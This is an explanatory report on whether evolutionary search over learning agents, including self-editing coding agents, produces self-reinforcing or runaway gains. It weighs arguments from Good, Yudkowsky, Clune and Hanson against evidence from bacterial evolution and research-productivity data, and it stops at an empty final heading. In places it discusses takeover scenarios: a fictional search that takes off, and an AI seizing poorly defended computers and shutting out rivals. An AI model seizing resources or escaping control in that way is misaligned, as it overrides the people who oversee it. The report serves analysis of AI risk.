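# Does Evolutionary Search over Learning Agents Produce Self-Reinforcing Gains?

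## Evolutionary search over learning agents, and what counts as self-reinforcing

Evolutionary search looks for good designs by trial and selection. A program makes varied copies of a candidate, scores them, keeps some as parents and repeats. The candidates can be shapes, schedules or strings of text. They can also be agents that learn, such as game players, robot controllers and, in work from 2025 and 2026, coding agents that edit their own source code. These coding agents raise the old possibility that the search might speed itself up by producing agents that are better at improving agents. Some researchers expect the gains from such a loop to keep accelerating, others expect each round to yield less than the one before, and others think the outcome depends on quantities that experiments can measure.

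### The evolutionary loop

Each round has four steps: variation, scoring, selection and inheritance. For example, suppose a simulated cart must stop at a line. An agent's policy is the learned rule that turns its observations into actions. The cart's policy is a single number, the distance before the line, in metres, at which it brakes. The cart needs 7 metres to stop, but the search isn't given this distance. Each trial earns 10 points, minus one for every metre by which the cart misses the line. This score is the policy's fitness, which the search uses for selection.

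| Generation | Braking distances (m) | Scores | Parents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 9, 14 | 4, 7, 8, 3 | 4 and 9 |
| 2 | 4, 9, 6, 11 | 7, 8, 9, 6 | 9 and 6 |

The first four policies are random guesses. The search keeps the best two and replaces the other two with randomly altered copies of them. The copy of 4 becomes 6, which improves it, and the copy of 9 becomes 11, which makes it worse. The search does not have to predict which change will help. The average score still rises from 5.5 to 7.5, and the best score rises from 8 to 9. The search needed only a two-metre change to reach the new best policy, 6, because it had kept 4.

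The same procedure works on neural networks, where it is called neuroevolution. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on the subject by Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025), describes a search that starts from 100 random sets of weights and keeps the best 20. The search then makes 80 new sets by crossover, which mixes the weights of two or more parents, and mutation, which changes a weight at random.

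Keeping only the top scorers often makes a search converge quickly but can leave the population with little variety, according to *The Basics*, the next chapter of the textbook. Some searches therefore store earlier candidates in an archive and may select any of them as parents. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a search over self-editing coding agents, uses benchmark scores to guide its choice of parents from such an archive, according to *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026).

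Most neural networks learn by gradient descent instead. An error function measures how wrong the network is, calculus gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the error, and all the weights move at once. Selection by score needs no derivative, so it can use signals such as whether a program passed its tests, or a reward that arrives long after the action that earned it. But it gets less information from each trial, which returns one number for the whole candidate, however many weights the candidate has. Some methods, such as evolution strategies, fall between the two. As Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) define it in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, an evolution strategy keeps a single network with weights θ, scores many copies of the form θ + σε, where ε is random noise and σ its size, and moves θ along the score-weighted sum of the noise.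 That sum estimates a gradient by sampling alone. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the weights of billion-parameter language models this way, so a large number of weights does not by itself rule out evolution.

### Selection above learning

The cart's policies did not learn during their trials. When candidates do learn, an inner loop trains or runs each agent, and an outer loop selects among the agents.

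*Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) describes a typical arrangement. In the inner loop, each of 150 agents trains for 1,000 episodes, or 100,000 time steps, adjusting its weights with a standard reinforcement learning method. The outer loop then scores every agent on 100 episodes that it did not train on. The top 15 become parents, the best two carry over unchanged, and 148 offspring replace the rest. Each generation requires 15 million training steps, and the run lasts 400 generations, for a total of 6 billion steps.

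Offspring in that design inherit the weights their parents had before learning, so every generation learns from scratch and selection favours agents that learn well. Population-based training instead trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest, including their learned weights.

An outer loop can change several things about an agent:

- its weights, either the starting values or the final ones;
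- its structure, such as the number of nodes and the connections between them;
- its training settings, such as how large a step it takes after each error;
- its learning rule, the formula that turns experience into changes of weight;
- its harness, if the agent runs on a language model.

The harness is the code around a base model, the pretrained language model that the agent calls. It controls the model's prompts, tools, memory and search. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat an agent as a model and a harness working in an environment. Any part of the model or harness that shapes the agent's choices is a decision component, such as a policy, a planner, a memory or a rule for choosing tools. Searches over language-model agents usually rewrite the harness and leave the base model unchanged, because editing code takes much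 less compute than training a large model.

### Who proposes the changes

Random mutation works well on lists of numbers but badly on program code, because a random change to a line of Python will usually break it. Language models offer a way around this. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) describes a loop in which the model reads several parent texts and writes a similar offspring, and it demonstrates the method on binary strings, mathematical expressions, English sentences, image prompts and Python code. The variation is no longer blind, because the model draws on what it learned in training about good code or prose.

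The program or agent that proposes changes is the improver. (Liu and colleagues use the word more widely, for the whole mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies them.) Their survey writes one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where X is the thing under improvement, Φ is the feedback on it, I is the improver and k counts the rounds. Much of the dispute about runaway gains concerns the small k on the I. With a fixed improver it might as well not be there, because the same proposer works on every generation. With an editable improver, round k can hand a different proposer to round k + 1.

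*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) orders existing systems by how far they change their own improvement process. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve evolve programs, while the rules for proposing and selecting those programs stay largely the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves agents that take part in the next round of changes. Hyperagents pairs an agent that does tasks with a second agent that improves it, and both can be revised. The survey counts a system as recursively self-improving if a change that the loop keeps alters how the next improvement is made. A system can meet this criterion without getting better at making improvements.

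### Four kinds of gain

The hope of runaway improvement goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones in turn. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea from Good to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in the 2000s defined recursive self-improvement as growth in a system's capacity to improve, not just in its performance at tasks. A loop can make a lot of progress without any such growth, so it helps to name the different kinds of progress separately.

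*Repeated gains* are several improvements found in one run, whatever their cause. Random guessing is enough to produce them. If a search draws 100 policies independently and keeps the best so far, the second draw beats the first with probability 1/2, the third is the best yet with probability 1/3, and so on. The best policy is therefore replaced 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 times on average, or about 4.2. Each replacement is a real improvement, but none depends on the earlier ones, because the later policies would still be found on the same draws if the earlier ones were deleted.

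*Accumulating gains* are improvements that build on earlier ones, as the cart's 6 built on 4, but don't necessarily make the next step easier. Sunehag (2026) gives an example in *From Grind to Grasp*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind. A machine must report whether a growing string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. From scratch, the task at length n takes n + 1 steps. If the machine has kept its previous answer and its place in the string, the task takes 2. Over 100 tasks, that makes 200 steps instead of 5,150. The saving grows with every task, but the hundredth task still takes the same two steps as the tenth. Among real agents, Liu and colleagues point to AIDE², a system that accumulated accepted rewrites of a research agent while the improver that produced them stayed fixed throughout the main run.

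*Self-reinforcing gains* make the next improvements take less time or work to find with the same resources. Sunehag's example is a search for words in an unsorted catalogue. The procedure sorts the entries into groups as it searches and keeps every group, including those it did not need at the time, so later searches start from a smaller group. Each round makes two more words findable within a fixed budget and takes less work than the round before. If the first division made in a round is undone, the next round takes as much work as that round did, which shows that the saving comes from the index of saved groups.

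This cannot go on indefinitely if the improvements stay the same size. If an improvement takes 100 steps to find and every round saves at least one whole step, the number of steps can fall at most 99 times. After that, the loop must find larger improvements in the same number of steps, or it stops reinforcing itself. Experiments with agents have shown a less strict form of this limit. Liu and colleagues report that MetaRSI-v1, a system that revises the policies governing its own updates, gained 7.2 points in a second round with an updated improver and 4.9 with the old one, from the same starting system and with matched budgets. But the gain per round declined with either improver, and the matched budgets did not include the resources used to update the improver.

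*Runaway* means self-reinforcing gains that continue over many rounds and reach a wide range of abilities. A catalogue search that sped up for a thousand rounds would not qualify, because it would still only look up words. Liu and colleagues find no proof of indefinitely accelerating improvement in the comparisons made so far.

### What a rising curve can establish

A curve of best score by round is evidence only of repeated gains, and noise in the test can make gains appear where there are none. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) consider a loop that tests 99 proposals, none better than the starting agent. The test is slightly noisy, and the loop accepts any proposal that outscores the current holder. As with the random guesses above, it accepts about 4.2 "improvements" on average. If the noise follows a bell curve, the reported gain averages 2.51 times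 the noise's standard deviation, or about 7.5 points when that standard deviation is 3 points. Retesting the final agent on tasks not used for selection would show no gain on average. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they rarely are when every candidate takes the same test. It is therefore a reference point for deciding when to doubt a reported gain, not an estimate of how much any real system's gains are overstated.

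A curve that bends upward does not show that the improver is getting better either. Suppose agents A and B both score zero, but any improver would raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. A run that moves from A to B shows an eightfold jump in its rate of progress with no change in the improver. Gains can also shrink because the agent is nearing a perfect score, even while the improver gets better.

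Chen and colleagues address this with a swap test. The experimenter gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting agent and the same budget, then compares the successors they produce on fresh tasks. Self-reinforcement requires the later improver's successors to do better. Runaway improvement would require that advantage to grow over repeated swaps, after accounting for the total resources used. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes the same distinction for robots, between a system that acts better and a procedure that teaches better.

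### Where the views part

Whether evolutionary search over learning agents can pass such tests, and keep passing them, turns on five questions.

Self-reinforcing gains depend on how well evolution searches. If useful changes are rare, or if selection mostly favors agents that scored well by luck, a loop has few real improvements to build on.

A coding agent's harness is itself code, so an agent that gets better at fixing software might also get better at fixing agents. But improving agents over many generations also requires judging which patches will help future generations, which is a different skill from writing a patch.

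The most direct way to test whether gains are self-reinforcing is to apply the swap test along a lineage, checking whether improved agents are better at producing further improvements than the agents that produced them.

Gains in later rounds are limited because test scores approach their maximum, computing budgets run out, and the easy changes are made first. Those who treat the outcome as an empirical question model this with a growth equation that compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of the next step.

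A search that rewrites only the harness leaves the base model's weights unchanged. If those weights limit how well the agent can perform with any harness, a better harness brings the agent closer to that limit without raising it.

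## The case for runaway gains

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could be set to work designing a better one. He also thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's page of quotations from him. That forecast was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

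Good's argument starts from a machine that already exists. Evolutionary search could be a way to get one, and then a way to keep improving it. Two later writers fill in most of the rest: Jeff Clune, a computer scientist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Put together, their case runs as follows:

1. Designing learning machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdoes people at all such tasks can design better machines than people can.
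2. Evolutionary search can find a machine like that with an affordable amount of computing, even if nobody knows how to design one by hand.
3. The search can get better at proposing changes, either because its candidates become easier to improve or because an intelligent program does the proposing.
4. Each gain in the ability to design leads to another gain at least as large, over many rounds.
5. The machine can make these gains quickly, with computers it already has or can rent.

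The first premise is true more or less by definition. The other four are empirical, and most of the dispute is about the fourth, which Good's argument does not support. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of ability, that successor designs one 5 points better than itself, the next gain is 2.5 points, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than 20 points better than the first. Ruling this out requires that an increase in a designer's intelligence produce an equal increase in the intelligence of what it designs. The philosopher David Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis.

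### Returns and delays

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942, to explain why both the size and the speed of returns matter. A reactor's behaviour depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. If this number is below one, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's reactor it was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

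The reaction grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them, each fission would have caused an average of only 0.9946 more, too few to sustain the reaction. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought that average to 1.0006, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that has to wait for new chip factories would improve slowly even if each improvement led to large further gains, while one that rewrites its own software could use its gains at once to improve further. Yudkowsky uses the reactor to introduce the two quantities, and says he isn't arguing that intelligence behaves like uranium.

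He lists several ways a runaway might start, and one of them is evolutionary search over self-changing agents: "a soup of self-modifying systems governed by a fitness evaluator". He imagines such a population going through smaller bursts of improvement before one that doesn't level off.

### Evolving the learner and its world

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, argues that an automated search could produce the first generally intelligent machine. His proposed "AI-generating algorithm" would search for the architectures of neural networks, the learning algorithms that train the networks, and the environments in which they learn. This search could be evolutionary, though Clune allows for other methods.

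Clune gives two main reasons. The first is that learned systems have overtaken hand-made ones before. Researchers in computer vision spent years writing detectors for edges and textures by hand, and fully learned systems began to outperform them around 2012. Clune expects learned components to replace the hand-made parts of the learning process too. The second reason is that the approach has already worked once, when natural evolution started with simple replicators and eventually produced the human mind.

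The search for environments matters because runaway gains have to reach a wide range of abilities. An agent that learns by playing Go against itself can become superb at Go but will never learn to write poetry. So Clune wants the search to keep inventing new challenges. He and his colleagues made a start with POET, a program that pairs simulated obstacle courses with agents that try to cross them. When an agent does well enough, the program creates a slightly altered version of its course. It discards the new course if it is too easy or if every agent finds it too hard. Otherwise, it pairs the course with a copy of the agent that handles it best. Often an agent got stuck on its course until the program replaced it with one from another course, which went on to do much better. But POET could vary only the hills, gaps and obstacles, so its agents learned only to cross rough ground.

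Natural evolution shows that a search of this kind can succeed with a whole planet and billions of years, but not that researchers have enough computation to run one. Clune describes the computation that evolution used as "unfathomable" and leaves open how far researchers can reduce it. He thinks his approach is more likely than hand design to reach general AI first, but with high uncertainty. His main argument is about reaching general AI, and it gives no reason to think that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

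In Gwern's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a researcher accidentally sets off a runaway while running an evolutionary search over learning programs. The search uses a descendant of AutoML-Zero, a real system that evolves learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. A few of the old runs scored oddly high. When a reviewer asks for error bars, the researcher starts another experiment, which begins the takeoff. The story shows how a runaway could start without anyone intending it, and how the early signs might be mistaken for noise, but as fiction it isn't evidence that such a search would work. One reader also questioned the compute involved. An evolutionary search needs a huge number of trial learners, so if a single trial can produce something smart enough to copy itself, why haven't slightly simpler systems already taken over that world?

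### Better proposals

Some designs are easier to improve than others. Suppose a robot's genome stores the lengths of its left and right legs as separate numbers. A mutation that lengthens one leg makes the robot limp, so a taller robot needs two matching mutations. If a single number sets both legs, one mutation is enough. Biologists call this capacity to produce useful variants evolvability. If selection favours designs with more of it, later improvements become easier to find, even though the rule that makes the mutations stays the same.

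Clune reports that when people kept changing the goal for networks that generate pictures, the networks became smaller and more modular. Their mutations were also much more likely to make sensible changes than nonsensical ones. For example, a mutation might enlarge both eyes of a face but would seldom scramble the whole image.

A search with a fixed goal tends to do worse because it keeps any quick hack that raises the score, and the hacks pile up. Lehman and Stanley tried novelty search, which ignores the score and rewards behaviour that hasn't appeared before. According to Clune, the resulting networks were more compact and produced more varied behaviour when mutated. But such networks did not adapt faster to new tasks when Clune and colleagues tested them. This result is the most relevant, because compactness and variety are only indirect signs of faster improvement. Clune says the question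 needs more research.

Language models could improve the proposals more directly. Blind mutation can learn about a design only by testing it, while a proposer that understands the task can work out where the better designs are. In the earlier example of the braking cart, policies of 4 and 9 metres scored 7 and 8 points, and mutation then found a policy of 6 metres. A proposer that knows each metre of error takes one point off a maximum of 10 can calculate the right distance from the first two scores. The first score puts it at 1 or 7 metres and the second at 7 or 11, so it must be 7.

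Yudkowsky made this point about human brains in *Surprised by Brains*, a 2008 dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic who know natural selection well but have never seen intelligence. The Skeptic can't see how anyone could judge a mutation without millions of tests. The Believer replies that the success of one design carries information about others, so a brain can examine a few and go straight to a much better one. One reader objected that the space of all possible programs has too little structure for this. Another answered that programmers search only a small part of that space and find plenty of useful software there.

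Language models clearly have some of this ability, since they can write working variants of code. But if a fixed model finds improvements ten times as fast as mutation does, the search speeds up tenfold only once.

### The argument from natural history

Natural selection took hundreds of thousands of years to build a complex adaptation. Then it produced brains with language, and people began designing complex machines within centuries. In evolutionary search over learning agents, a slow outer search similarly produces fast inner learners, so perhaps those learners will also outpace the process that made them. Yudkowsky conceded that the dialogue offers only a surface analogy, but his later argument is more specific.

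The case for runaway gains starts with the fossil record. If brains had become much harder to improve as they got better, each step in human evolution should have taken far longer than the last. Yudkowsky sees no sign of this, putting about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus* and about 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. The next step is to suppose that a mind does the work natural selection used to do, which Yudkowsky calls "folding in". If outside pressure adds one unit of ability per round, ability goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If each round instead adds as much as the mind's current ability, it goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16.

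The fossil evidence is thin. Brain size is a poor measure of thinking, and Yudkowsky admits to some hand-waving about tools, campfires and throat shapes. Selection may also have come to favour intelligence more strongly over time, which would hide falling returns. He replies that this could have sped up evolution only so much, because a mutation that depends on another can't spread until the other is common. The argument for runaway gains also feeds ability back into the process that improves it, and this step assumes that ability converts into progress at a constant rate, which can't be established from fossils.

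Yudkowsky expects a self-improving mind either to stall without outside help or to take off, with only a narrow range in between where it improves slowly and steadily. Years of steady self-improvement without acceleration would therefore be evidence against his argument.

### Is evolution a good guide?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks human capabilities leapt ahead for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. For most of evolutionary history, what an animal learned was lost when it died. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Human culture then let people pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, progress jumped because culture preserved learning that had previously been lost. AI developers don't lose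 learning on that scale, because they use most of their computing power to train one large model and keep the result. Pope thinks AI could improve very quickly by doing AI research or refining its own training data, but he says the human case is no evidence for this.

His reply is stronger against ordinary AI training than against evolutionary search, because some evolutionary searches do discard what their agents learn. In the experiment with 150 agents described earlier, every generation learned from scratch. If offspring inherited the trained weights instead, a lineage could build up 40 million steps of learning over the 400 generations. That might well cause a jump in performance, but only once, because after that change the search would no longer be discarding that learning. Population-based training already passes on learned weights, so it has less waste to remove.

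Some critics of Pope point out that many animals learn from their parents but none built a civilisation, so passing on knowledge can't by itself explain why humans did. It may matter whether each generation passes on more than it received. Others say that AI systems that refine their own training data are doing much what human culture did. Pope grants a moderate similarity, but doesn't think these systems have as much wasted learning to recover. A newer objection is that models that reason at great length before answering have a long inner process under a slower outer one, as in evolution. The parallel is loose, because training can adjust a model using the contents of its reasoning, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its genes.

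Steven Byrnes raises a different objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence). He argues that automated search suits things that take little compute to run and are too complicated to design by hand, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles that people can understand. He therefore expects people to invent the important learning algorithms and use automated search to adjust their settings. He prefers an analogy in which the genome corresponds to the training code, a lifetime of learning to a training run, and evolution to the work of human engineers.

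When GPT-3 was the leading language model, Byrnes pointed out that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm. His objection counts against the kind of blind search in Gwern's story. It has less force when a language model proposes the changes, because the model can do an engineer's work of reading code, finding what is wrong and writing a new version. The argument for such a search relies little on the analogy with natural evolution, because the search's prospects depend on how good the model is at engineering and whether the search makes it better.

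### Improving the designer or its tools

Yudkowsky's main opponent on these questions has been the economist Robin Hanson, who expects progress to come from many small innovations spread across a large economy. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects their exchanges from 2008 onwards, Hanson cites Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools to help it build better computer tools. The team was years ahead of everyone else, but it never achieved runaway gains, and Hanson asks why a self-improving AI should be any different.

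Yudkowsky's answer is what he calls recursivity, the speed at which the output of a process feeds back into the process. Engelbart's tools made his team's work easier, but the same human brains had to design the next set. Yudkowsky argues that farming, science and computers all have this limit because none of them let people reinvest the proceeds in larger brains or faster neurons, while an AI that could rewrite its own algorithms would not have it.

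By that standard, a search that rewrites only an agent's harness looks rather like Engelbart's team, because the tools improve but the base model that designs the next set stays the same. The comparison isn't exact, since a better harness can also improve the agent's planning, which could make the same model a better designer.

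## The case for shrinking gains

People who expect shrinking gains can accept that a loop feeds its improvements back into itself, but they think the difficulty of finding the next improvement grows faster than the loop's ability to find it. Their best evidence comes from bacteria and industrial research, which have much longer track records than self-editing agents.

### Easy improvements come first

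A random search tends to find the large, common improvements before the small, rare ones. Suppose mutation changes the cart's braking distance by up to 5 metres in either direction, with every change in that range equally likely. If the policy is 2 metres off, 40% of mutations bring it closer. At 1 metre off, 20% do, and at half a metre, 10%. The helpful mutations also help less, because less error remains. If the search discards harmful mutations, the average gain per trial falls from 0.4 points to 0.1 and then to 0.025. Each time the error halves, the average gain falls to a quarter.

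A better proposer can offset some of this. If the search shrinks its mutations in proportion to the remaining error, 40% of them still help, and the gain per trial falls only from 0.4 to 0.2 and then 0.1. The gains still shrink, partly because the cart can get a perfect score. Living things are a better test because they have no obvious perfect score.

### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor, in flasks with a little glucose. Every day researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium, where it grows back a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze samples, so they can later thaw an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants. Fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates in that competition.

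Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, followed fitness over 50,000 generations and fitted a power law:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

Here w is average fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. The curve has no ceiling, but it flattens quickly. Fitness rises 46% over the first 10,000 generations and 1.7% between generations 50,000 and 60,000. If it keeps following this curve, the bacteria would need about 286,000 generations, or 119 years at the experiment's pace, to reach twice the ancestor's fitness, and about 20 million generations to reach three times.

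A curve that levels off at 1.70 also fitted the early data fairly well. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues compared the two curves in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), using new measurements of nine populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the curve with a ceiling predicted a fitness gain of 1.3% and the power law predicted 3.9%, while the actual gain was 5.1%. A slowing curve therefore need not have a ceiling, but if tripling fitness takes 20 million generations, the lack of a ceiling gives little support to the case for runaway gains.

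Fitness here means success against a competitor. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone. The time scale could also matter, because fitness per generation can keep rising after fitness per daily cycle has levelled off. Fink and Manhart (2026) reanalysed the competitions with both measures in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*. They found the same long-term trend with each, although the two measures ranked the populations differently at almost every time point.

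One explanation for the shrinking gains is that a given mutation helps a fit strain less than an unfit one, an effect biologists call diminishing-returns epistasis. The review *Epistasis and evolution* describes similar slowdowns in yeast and in viruses that infect bacteria. Another explanation is that the good mutations run out. *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (2024) measured how disrupting each gene with an insertion affects fitness, in lineages spanning 50,000 generations. The share of harmful mutations hardly changed, but the supply of strongly beneficial ones fell sharply, which is direct evidence that easy improvements come first.

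According to *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014), a slowing fitness curve is compatible with several models, including some in which mutations don't interact, so the curve's shape alone can't show which model is correct. The same caution applies to a flattening score curve from a search over agents.

Some of what limits the bacteria's gains may not apply to software. The bacteria don't mix genes by mating, so when two lineages carry different good mutations, one lineage usually drives out the other, and the losing lineage's mutation disappears. A language model can read two parent programs and try to combine their improvements.

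### When the mutation process changes

Bacteria don't redesign their mutation process on purpose, but in three of the nine populations it changed by accident, and their mutation rates rose about a hundredfold. These three were the fittest at every time point that Lenski and colleagues tested. Even so, between generations 40,000 and 60,000 their fitness rose by an average of 5.9%, against 4.7% for the other six. Progress was only slightly faster with a hundred times as many mutations, and with so few populations even that difference may not be real.

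In another population, a piece of mobile DNA began inserting copies of itself around the genome. This population had the lowest fitness of the nine and gained the least. Lenski and colleagues suspect that the insertions, which tend to break genes outright, left less room for fine adjustment, but they call this conjecture. If they are right, a change in how variation arises can help at first and make later improvement harder.

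None of these populations had a proposer that could work out which mutations to try. The biologist Paul Rainey and his co-workers ask whether natural selection can bias mutations toward useful outcomes, and argue that this would be consistent with how selection acts among lineages in changing environments. A language model can already read the code and choose its changes accordingly, so the hundredfold mutation rate is a good guide to the value of more proposals, but not of better ones.

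### More researchers for the same progress

Human researchers do choose what to try. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures how much progress they get for their effort. For most fields, it divides the yearly growth rate of some output, such as crop yields, by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by a skilled worker's wage. In its best-known case, computer chips, the density of components kept doubling at a steady pace, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

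The *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) repeats the calculations with GDP per person in place of the wage, and the declines remain:

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.4% | 16 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.6% | 12 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.4% | 28 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −2.4% | 29 |

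For drugs, output is the number of approvals per year. One of the two measures for cotton showed productivity rising by 2.4% a year rather than falling.

These declines don't rule out self-reinforcing gains, because the researchers in the data were people, and denser chips did not make them much smarter. Whether a loop reinforces itself depends on how much harder each step gets compared with how much the last step helps. By the appendix's estimates, each doubling of chip density required about 15% more research than the one before, while each doubling of productivity across the US economy required about six times as much. An AI that doubled its own research output with each step would easily keep up with a 15% increase but not with a sixfold one. The growth equation later in the report makes this comparison exact.

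The unit of progress also matters. Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth, so going from a thousand components to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. In absolute terms, each researcher added far more components in 2014 than in 1971.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, dispute measurements that divide this year's growth by this year's researchers, because research adds to a stock of knowledge that contributes to growth over many years. Their objection is reasonable, but if research effort grows steadily, a fixed delay lowers every year's figure by the same proportion, so it can't produce a long decline unless the delay gets longer or something else changes.

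*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. Fort and colleagues linked patents to US firms from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per dollar of research had risen. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents, compared with about 39% more by the mid-2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth held steady, while the growth that patents don't explain fell. If this is right, some of the slowdown may come from things like regulation or market structure, which a search running on a server wouldn't face in the same way. However, Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and the ones that matter most for growth might still be getting harder to find.

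### The cost of scoring

A program may be able to write a new agent in minutes, but the search still has to run the agent to find out whether it is better. Halving the size of an improvement quadruples the number of test tasks needed to detect it. Suppose two agents each solve about half of their test tasks. For a true difference of 10 percentage points to be twice its standard error, each agent needs about 200 independent tasks. A difference of 5 points takes about 800, and a difference of 1 point takes about 20,000.

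The late gains in Lenski and colleagues' bacteria were so small that the team ran 1,134 three-day competitions to measure them, with 42 for each population at each of three time points.

Testing agents on longer tasks takes more agent time. Running 800 tasks takes about 13 hours of agent time if each task lasts a minute, and more than two years if each lasts a day. A search can't use short tasks forever, because once every agent solves them, the results no longer show which agents are better. Extra computers let the tests run in parallel, but they don't reduce the total computation, and no generation can finish before its slowest necessary test. A hundred successive generations scored on day-long tasks would therefore take at least a hundred days, however many computers the search had.

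Scoring an improver takes even more runs, because the search has to let it produce successors and then test them. With ten successors and 800 tasks for each, scoring one improver takes 8,000 runs.

The search can reduce the amount of testing it needs by comparing both agents on the same tasks, which cancels some of the noise, and by dropping obvious failures early. A better proposer also wastes fewer tests on bad candidates. But the search must still wait for long tasks to finish, unless performance on short tasks predicts performance on long ones. If it does, the search can go much faster, but it may start selecting agents that are good only at the short tasks.

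### Limits from the parts left alone

A search that changes one component can fix only the failures that component causes. Suppose an agent fails 40 tasks out of 100. The harness causes 24 of these failures, perhaps because it loses track of files, and the other 16 occur because the base model can't do the reasoning. If each round of harness search fixes half of the remaining harness failures, the gains are 12 tasks, then 6, 3 and 1.5. The agent never passes more than 84 tasks, even if its improver doesn't get worse.

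Testing time also limits how much faster each round can get. If writing changes takes four hours and testing them takes six, an improver that writes instantly makes the round only about 1.7 times as fast.

The line between the components can move, though. A better harness might break a hard problem into steps that the same model can manage, which would make some of those 16 failures solvable. Something like this happened in Lenski's flasks. Glucose limits growth there, but the medium also contains citrate, which the ancestor couldn't eat. One of the 12 populations evolved the ability to eat it. The standard fitness tests don't work on bacteria with that ability, so the researchers left out the population's later data when they fitted the power law. The smooth curve therefore doesn't show what happened to that population after it began eating citrate.

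### Hanson's many small innovations

Robin Hanson questions whether one self-improving loop can leave everyone else behind. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he imagined UberTool, a company whose tools help improve one another. UberTool keeps the improvements secret until it is productive enough to take over most industries. Hanson agrees that tools often improve one another, but thinks these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. He counts at most three in history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

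Engelbart's team was the closest real case Hanson knew of, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have saved it, even if Engelbart could have seen modern software. Useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

Suppose a closed project searching over agents finds 10 improvements a month, while everyone else together finds and publishes 100. If the project ignores outside work, it falls far behind. If it copies everything and shares nothing, it has 110 improvements to the others' 100, a lead of 10%. To move twice as fast as the others, it would have to find as many improvements as all of them combined.

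Hanson doesn't claim that this always holds. He expects larger leads when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when winning once makes it easier to win again. He expects smaller leads when information leaks or competitors need each other's products. He notes that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, while farming and industry spread more evenly, mainly because information leaked more. Yudkowsky accepts Hanson's list of factors but thinks cumulative advantage and recursivity matter most. He adds that an AI might seize poorly defended computers and then keep rivals off them.

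Even if Hanson is right, the field as a whole could still speed up, with thousands of groups running evolutionary searches and copying one another's best agents without any of them getting far ahead. A single loop is more likely to get far ahead if progress depends on one or two crucial changes to the improver than if it depends on thousands of small fixes to prompts, tools and tests, because other people will find most of those fixes.

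## When feedback outpaces rising difficulty

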